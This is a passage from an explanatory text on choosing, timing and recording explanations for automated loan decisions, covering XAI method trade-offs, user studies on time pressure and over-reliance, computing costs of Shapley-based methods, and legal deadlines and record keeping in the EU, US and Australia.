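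In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties they consider relevant to the Act. The table gives some of the ratings for five of the methods. DiCE is a program that generates several different counterfactuals.

| Method | Names only relevant features | Misses no relevant features | Stable | Uses few features |
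|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Surrogate decision tree | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

No method is rated highest on everything. Anchors are the shortest explanations but are unstable, while SHAP is rated highest for faithfulness but gives longer explanations. The ratings are judgements, not measurements. ChatGPT produced the first set, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every score after reviewing the literature. SHAP's top marks for relevance are hard to reconcile with the examples in which it gives a decisive feature a score of zero. The researchers caution that the ratings do not prove compliance. A lender could use them to draw up a shortlist, but would still have to test the methods on its own model.

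A lender can still explain a single refusal, but given the proofs by Günther and colleagues described earlier, it should be wary of broad promises such as "a higher income will improve your score".

### A procedure for choosing

Neither the guidance nor the law sets a level of accuracy, so the organisation has to choose one. It can do so in six steps.

1. Name the recipient and the task the explanation is for.
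2. Set the lowest fidelity that is acceptable for that task.
3. Take the simplest explanation that reaches it.
4. State what the explanation leaves out.
5. Offer more detail in layers.
6. Test the explanation with recipients.

A team has to set the minimum fidelity before it looks for a simple explanation. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever fidelity an attractive short explanation has.

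The minimum fidelity can often be 100% for a claim about the recipient's own case. A lender can check the claim "we would have accepted you without the high debt" by running the model once with the debt lowered. It needs averages only for claims about many cases, and an average can hide a serious failure. If a surrogate agrees with the model on 99% of 10,000 applicants, it is wrong about 100 of them. If all 100 belong to a minority group of 500, the fidelity for that group is 80%. The lender should set a minimum for each group as well as overall.

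The simplest explanation should be the one that is easiest for the recipient to understand, which may not be the one with the fewest features. A team that picks the best of many explanations on one set of test cases should check its choice on new cases, because the top score may be partly luck.

Giving a short explanation first, with more detail on request, reduces the conflict between accuracy and simplicity but doesn't remove it. Many people will read only the short explanation, so it must be true on its own, and the later layers should add to it without correcting it. Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanations that are the same for everyone, those that respond to a user's question, and those that work as a two-way conversation. In 2021 they knew of no system of the last kind. Language models now make such conversations easy to build, but each answer is a new explanation that may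 be unfaithful, so the system should check its answers against the opaque model.

More detail can also expose the model. Phillips and colleagues warn that someone may be able to combine several harmless explanations to uncover proprietary information. For the loan model, eight answers would reveal the whole table. In the EU, a company can't use this risk as a reason to refuse every explanation. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

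### The applicant, the caseworker and the auditor

The refused applicant wants to know why the lender refused, whether its records are right and what would change the outcome. "Missed payment" is the shortest candidate, but the lender accepts half the people with a missed payment in the loan table. "High debt and a missed payment" is the simplest explanation that is correct for everyone it covers. The first layer of the letter could read:

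"We declined your application because you have high debt and missed a payment. We would have accepted you if just one of these had been true. We also considered your job history, but it did not change the decision."

The second layer would give the amount of debt the lender counts as high, the date of the missed payment and a way to dispute either record. The third would list all the data and the score. The first sentence alone would probably satisfy the US rule on reasons, while the second gives the kind of information the EU Court suggested.

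A caseworker must decide whether to follow the model's recommendation, and may find that a record is wrong. The linear surrogate gets every decision right, but it understates the effect of removing the high debt. A caseworker who relied on it after learning that the debt was an error would wrongly refuse the applicant again. The minimum should therefore apply to the effect of a correction, not to the score. The lender can meet it with four exact numbers, which are no harder to read than the surrogate.

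| Situation | Score (the lender declines at 60 or more) |
|---|---|
| The records are right | 90 |
| The high debt is an error | 50 |
| The missed payment is an error | 40 |
| The short job history is an error | 80 |

If two records might be wrong, the caseworker should run the model again instead of adding up the differences. The display should also flag applications unlike those in the training data, since a similar warning helped people correct the apartment model's errors.

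The auditor needs an account of the whole model and has time to study it. For the loan model, the simplest explanation that is accurate enough is the full formula with its interaction. A real opaque model would have no such formula, so the auditor would need a surrogate, a measure of its fidelity for each group, the settings of any attribution method, and permission to query the model. Queries matter because the lender's data may not contain the cases needed to test an explanation. To check whether a surrogate has mistaken renting for high debt, the auditor can change only whether a person rents and see whether the model's score stays the same.

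The lender should test the applicant's letter by asking readers to use it to answer a question such as "Would the lender have accepted this person without the high debt?" The lender knows the answer, and a reader who merely likes the letter may get it wrong. Sovrano and colleagues note that legal explanations can address an average customer, so the lender needs a representative group of readers, not a different letter for every applicant. If a quarter of them think both problems must be fixed, the lender should rewrite the second sentence and check the new wording against the model.

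Sometimes no explanation is both accurate enough and simple enough. The lender can then make a narrower claim, for instance by explaining only the refusals that a short rule covers exactly, and have a caseworker decide the others. If too many cases fall outside the rule, the lender has good reason to reconsider its choice of model and accept a less accurate one that people can read.

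## Setting the timeframe for an explanation

A caseworker needs an explanation before deciding on a loan, and a refused applicant needs one in time to correct a mistake or apply elsewhere. In its guidance, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises government agencies to consider "defining appropriate timeframes" for explanations in their own use case. It gives no number, and a single number wouldn't work because the timeframe depends on how long the recipient has to act, how long the explanation takes to compute, how long the law allows, and how long afterwards somebody may still ask for it. These periods range from seconds to years. A lender can meet a 30-day legal deadline and still explain a refusal too late for an applicant whose offer on a house lapses in two weeks.

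### How long the recipient has

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), the first version of NIST's report on explainable AI, placed explanations along two dimensions. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech summarises these as the time the recipient has to respond and the level of detail. The consultancy PwC commented that both were important but proposed a third, the recipient's prior knowledge, because people who know more need less detail. An organisation that trains its caseworkers in advance can therefore give them shorter explanations later.

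The final version describes explanations by their detail, format and degree of interaction, and mentions time to respond only in its examples. Besides the tornado alert, Phillips and colleagues describe people debugging a system, who may need time to study a long technical account. They add that a little more information may help, even in an urgent alert, when false alarms have led people to stop responding.

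*What are the contextual factors?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), advises organisations to explain the consequences and safety testing first when a decision is urgent. It says that people with little time are more likely to want to know what a decision means for them and whether the system is safe and reliable. That order suits a patient who needs treatment now. But the reasons for the decision still have to follow, because evidence that a system is usually reliable won't reveal a mistake in this patient's record.

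The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doubts that an explanation can work as a safeguard when time is short. Under US law, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), the FDA takes the view that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this condition because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. It also warns that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Developers can still sell such software, but it remains a device under the FDA's oversight.

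The FDA illustrates the difference with software that predicts cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if the software estimates a patient's future risk and meets the other conditions, but it does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has still not defined "time critical". A developer whose software predicts events over the next three days would have to guess whether the agency would enforce the rules.

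### What people do with explanations in a hurry

Experiments support the FDA's concern about reliance. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 people 20 minutes of logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. An AI system recommended a medicine and named a symptom that supported it. Its advice was the best available in about 60% of puzzles, acceptable but second-best in 20%, and wrong in 20%. Some participants saw the advice at once, and others only after giving a first answer. Some also worked against a timer, with a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle.

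The table shows the averages. Participants got half a point for an acceptable medicine. Over-reliance is how often they gave the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best.

| Advice and explanation | Time per puzzle: no timer | Time per puzzle: timer | Accuracy: no timer | Accuracy: timer | Over-reliance: no timer | Over-reliance: timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 s | 44 s | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
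| Shown first | 76 s | 41 s | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79 s | 55 s | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

Among people who saw the advice first, the timer nearly halved the time per puzzle, but they copied far more of the bad advice. Their accuracy fell only slightly because most of the advice was good. Under time pressure, showing the advice second reduced this copying but added 14 seconds per puzzle. At these speeds, a person would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with the advice first and about 22 with it second. Whether the extra speed is worth the extra copying depends on how much harm a mistake does.

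Swaroop and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the timer was present only some of the time. The 159 participants worked at about the same pace after it disappeared, so habits formed under time pressure may persist once the pressure is gone. Neither experiment shows what effect the explanations had, because all the advice came with one. Participants could also easily check the explanations against rules on the screen, which people can rarely do at work.

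Specialists also rely more on AI when they are rushed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate, a display of the cells it had detected and an explanation based on typical examples. For half the images, they had ten seconds. The researchers measured reliance as

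reliance = |final − first estimate| / (|final − AI estimate| + |final − first estimate|).

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. The countdown raised average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54.

The AI still helped overall under the countdown, reducing the experts' average error from 15.3 percentage points to 12.2. But a small error can matter if it crosses a threshold. For example, one common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. By that threshold, the AI led experts to correct a wrong answer 29 times and to abandon a right one 38 times, out of 560 estimates. Half of the 38 harmful changes happened with the countdown and half without, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. That difference comes from few cases, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it statistically.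 As in the puzzle experiments, the explanation came together with the advice, so its own effect is unknown.

People may skip explanations even when they have plenty of time. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set no time limit and asked 283 people to predict which students would drop out of university, then showed them an AI system's prediction and let them decide again. People took less than five seconds over the second decision in 44.8% of cases. The researchers also hid an instruction in one of the explanations, and 87% of the people who were shown it did not follow it. In that case, the AI agreed with everyone's own answer, and people generally spent only about half as long on a prediction that agreed with theirs.

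Format greatly affected reading time. Compared with a prediction alone, the same explanatory information took an estimated 1.9 times as long to read as highlighted data, 3.2 times as long as a bar chart and 4.0 times as long as written text. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations for very small screens, two structured formats caused about 42% and 59% as much delay as unstructured explanations. When people must act quickly, a team can save reading time by changing the layout before cutting any content.

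The three-sentence refusal letter proposed earlier has 39 words, which take about ten seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A caseworker with ten seconds could read the letter but not check it against the applicant's records. For decisions this fast, an organisation should first teach staff when the system tends to fail, then show them only a warning as they decide, and review the reasons afterwards.

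### How long an explanation takes to compute

*Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes the time people need to interpret an explanation from the time software takes to produce it. For methods that query the model, the software's time depends mostly on how many times they run the model. The four exact scores recommended earlier for the caseworker require four runs, which take 8 milliseconds in total if each run takes 2 milliseconds.

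Sampling methods take much longer. When software averages m independent random draws, the typical error of the result is

error = σ / √m,

where σ is the standard deviation of a single draw. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws. In the loan model, high debt adds 20 points in half the orders of arrival and 40 in the other half, so σ is 10. With 25 random orders, its Shapley value of 30 would have a typical error of 2 points, and with 100 orders, 1 point. Nobody would sample here, since eight runs give the exact answer, but with thirty features there is often no choice.

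Suppose each explanation requires 5,000 runs of a larger model, at 2 milliseconds a run. One explanation then takes 10 seconds, which is tolerable for one applicant, but explaining all 100,000 of a company's daily decisions would take a million seconds of computing. A day has 86,400 seconds, so about 12 processors would have to run continuously. The company can reduce the load by explaining fewer decisions. The table is based on the assumption that the company refuses one application in five and that one refused applicant in a hundred asks for a detailed explanation.

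| What the company explains | Explanations per day | Computing per day | Processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision, with half the sampling error | 100,000 | 1,111 hours | 47 |
| Every decision | 100,000 | 278 hours | 12 |
| Every refusal | 20,000 | 56 hours | 3 |
| Refusals when the applicant asks | 200 | 33 minutes | 1 |

These figures assume that the work is spread evenly over 24 hours. If all the decisions came in an eight-hour day and each needed an immediate explanation, the work would need 35 processors instead of 12. Splitting each explanation across ten processors would cut the wait from ten seconds to about one, but the total amount of computing would stay the same.

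Methods that make explanations more stable can also be slow. At this speed, running the model on LIME's 1,000 altered copies would take 2 seconds, while the 100,000 that S-LIME sometimes used would take more than three minutes. Averaging over background cases also adds runs. With 100 background cases, 5,000 runs cover only 50 sets of features.

Computing explanations in advance means that nobody has to wait for them. A bank that reviews its customers' credit limits every month could prepare the explanations overnight. This works only if the bank already has the inputs, and it must discard a stored explanation when it corrects a record or retrains the model. Explaining on request avoids computing explanations that nobody asks for, but the bank must be able to run the model exactly as it was on the day of the decision.

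### Networks trained to explain

Another way to save time is to train a second neural network to produce the explanations. FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues published in 2022, does this for Shapley values. Once trained, the explainer network takes in an applicant's data and returns the scores for all the features in a single pass. During training, it learns to make the following error small, on average over many inputs x and many sets of features T:

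[ v(T) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x) ]², with the sum over the features i in T.

Here v is defined as in the Shapley formula, ∅ is the empty set, and φᵢ(x) is the network's score for feature i. The sets are drawn with KernelSHAP's weights. KernelSHAP solves this least-squares problem from scratch for each applicant, while FastSHAP trains one network to solve it for all applicants. The training doesn't require calculating true Shapley values first.

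The scores may not add up to the right total, so FastSHAP can divide the difference equally among the features. Suppose an explainer gave the loan applicant 27 points for high debt, 41 for the missed payment and 9 for short job history. These add up to 77, which is 3 short of the correct total of 80, so each feature would get one more point, making 28, 42 and 10. The first two scores would still be 2 points away from the true values of 30 and 40, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate.

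In tests on tabular data and images, Jethani and colleagues found that FastSHAP gave accurate explanations orders of magnitude faster than methods that sample for each input. The loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller on another model, so a company has to measure it. A single pass through FastSHAP's network provides no estimate of its error, whereas a sampling method's error can be estimated from the spread of its draws. The company can run both FastSHAP and a sampling method on several hundred past decisions, using enough samples to make the sampling error negligible, and compare the scores. It should do this separately for each group of applicants, because the network will probably be least accurate for people unlike those in its training data.

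Training the explainer also takes computation. If it takes 50 million runs of the model, the company could have used those runs to produce 10,000 slow explanations. A company that explains 100,000 decisions a day reaches that number in under three hours. One that answers 200 requests a day needs 50 days, so if it retrains its model and explainer every month, training the explainer takes more computation than it saves.

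A learned explainer is therefore most useful for live displays and for scanning large numbers of decisions for oddities. For a refusal letter, the lender can use the explainer to suggest which facts matter, then check each claim by running the model itself. A claim such as "We would have accepted you without the high debt" takes one run to check.

### How long the law allows

Legal deadlines are much longer than computing times, so a slow method rarely causes an organisation to miss one. Staff are more likely to need the time to find records and check the wording. The table compares the deadlines in four legal systems. Each rule has exceptions, so an organisation should check the current text before relying on these periods.

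| Rule | What starts the period | Time to respond | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: access request under the GDPR | The person's request | One month | Two months, for complex or numerous requests |
| US: notice of a credit refusal under Regulation B | The lender's receipt of a completed application | 30 days | – |
| US: reasons for the refusal, if the notice only offered them | The applicant's request, within 60 days of the notice | 30 days | – |
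| Australia: statement of reasons under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act | The person's request, normally within 28 days of receiving the written decision | 28 days | – |
| California: request for information about an automated decision under the state's privacy rules | The person's request | 45 days | 45 days |

The EU period applies to the explanation that CK sought from Dun & Bradstreet, because the Court based the right to that explanation on the GDPR's right of access. A company that needs an extension must tell the person within the first month and explain why.

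Of the four laws, only the US one lets people get reasons without asking, but lenders can choose to send only an offer of reasons. An applicant might then wait 30 days for the notice, take 60 days to reply and wait another 30 for the reasons, a total of 120 days from the application. An applicant refused because of a false record would then go four months without knowing which record to dispute.

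The Australian Act covers decisions that officials make under federal law, so it doesn't apply to a private lender. In California, businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must confirm receipt of a request within ten business days. The state's privacy law exempts data that a federal financial privacy law covers, so much of a typical loan file falls outside these rules.

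Article 86 of the EU's AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive give people a right to an explanation but set no fixed deadline for it, although national law may add one for credit assessments. A month is a sensible upper limit in these cases, because the same person could usually make an access request under the GDPR, which must normally be answered within a month. None of these rules sets a deadline for giving an explanation to a caseworker who is deciding whether to follow a model's advice, so organisations have to set their own.

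### How long an explanation must stay possible

A person may challenge a decision long after the organisation has replaced the model. Suppose the lender writes to the applicant, "We would have accepted you without the high debt", and later lowers the highest score it accepts to 45. Without the debt, the applicant would have scored 50, which no longer passes. A reviewer who tested the letter on the new system would see a refusal and conclude that the letter was false, although it was true when the lender sent it.

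To repeat an explanation exactly, the lender needs to have kept:

- the inputs as the model received them, including any corrections or conversions
- the version of the model and the cut-off
- the baseline or background cases
- the explanation software, its settings and the random seed, the number that determines which random draws it makes
- the score, the decision and the explanation that the lender sent.

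Shapley values depend on the baseline, so a reviewer who uses the wrong one might get 22.5 points for the missed payment instead of 40 and accuse the lender of misreporting a correct figure. Using the same random seed lets a reviewer reproduce the original sampling error, but it doesn't make the explanation more accurate. Even with the same seed, different hardware can give slightly different numbers, which is a reason to store the original explanation as well.

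The record of a decision should identify the specific version of the model, not just "the current model". In its comment on the NIST draft, PwC noted that many companies retrain their models constantly, so the accuracy of an explanation can keep changing. An organisation that rents a model has less control, because the supplier may withdraw the old version. It should either secure access to old versions in its contract or produce and store the explanation when it makes the decision. For a language model, the record must also include the full prompt, any documents or tool results the model received, and the settings that control randomness in its answers.

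Storing all this need not take much space. The lender stores one copy of each model version and records the version number with each decision. If one decision takes up a kilobyte, 100,000 decisions a day come to about 37 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a more serious constraint. The GDPR prohibits keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so a company needs a deletion date and a reason for it.

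The legal minimum for keeping records may be too short. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision, but the applicant has up to five years to sue for discrimination. A lender that deletes everything after 25 months may have to defend a decision it can no longer explain. Under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but many disputes last longer than that.

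Government bodies may have less freedom to delete data. The Digital Transformation Agency warns that prompts, inputs and raw outputs may count as Commonwealth records, which agencies must keep for periods that the National Archives of Australia sets. It also tells agencies to make sure a staff member can answer questions in a court or tribunal about an AI system's action. That person will need the records, and enough knowledge of the old system to interpret them.

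An organisation can test whether its records are complete. Each quarter, someone who didn't work on the original decisions could pick 20 old ones at random and try to reproduce both the score and the explanation. If they fail, the organisation learns that a file is missing while there may still be time to recover it.

### Working back from the recipient's deadline

A team should begin with the last moment at which the explanation would still be useful, and subtract everything that has to happen before then:

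latest time to send = recipient's deadline − time to act on the explanation − time to deliver it.

Suppose the applicant has found a house and the seller will wait 14 days. Correcting a false payment record takes ten days and a letter takes two days to arrive, so the lender must send the explanation within two days of the refusal, or within four if it uses email. The 30-day legal limit is irrelevant here, although the lender must still obey it in less urgent cases.

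The team then chooses a method that fits within the remaining time. If the preferred method is too slow, the team can prepare explanations in advance, use more processors or make a narrower claim that takes fewer runs to check. It should not accept a less faithful explanation merely to save computing time if the recipient loses nothing by waiting, as when a refused applicant waits ten seconds for a letter.

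If the recipient has too little time to read and check the explanation, faster software won't help. The organisation can slow the decision, for example by making staff record their own view before they see the advice, as in the puzzle experiment. If it can't, it should stop counting the explanation as a safeguard and rely on testing, warnings and later review.

Here is a possible schedule for a US lender that decides 10,000 applications a year and refuses 2,000 of them, about eight per working day.

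| When | Recipient | What the lender provides |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision, in under a second | Caseworker | The four exact scores, and a warning if the application is unusual |
| On the day of the refusal, and never more than 30 days after the completed application | Applicant | The three-sentence letter, with a way to dispute the records |
| Within five working days of a request | Applicant | The amount of debt, the date of the missed payment, all the data used and the score |
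| Within two working days of a correction | Applicant and caseworker | A new decision based on the corrected records |
| For six years after the refusal, or until any open dispute ends | Reviewer, auditor or court | The full record, with the means to run the old model again |

The six years cover the five in which an applicant can sue, plus one in case the lender learns of a lawsuit late. The times of two and five working days are choices, and the lender should adjust them after measuring how long its staff take. It should look at the slowest cases as well as the average. If 95 of 100 applicants get an answer in a day and five wait two months, the average is about four days, but those five answers came later than any reasonable deadline.

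The lender also needs to decide in advance which model to use after a correction. If the high debt turns out to be an error and the cut-off has since fallen to 45, the old model would have accepted the applicant at 50 and the new one would refuse. Running both shows that the false record caused the original refusal. The fairest rule is probably to give the applicant the result they would have had without the lender's mistake, which requires the lender to have kept the old model.
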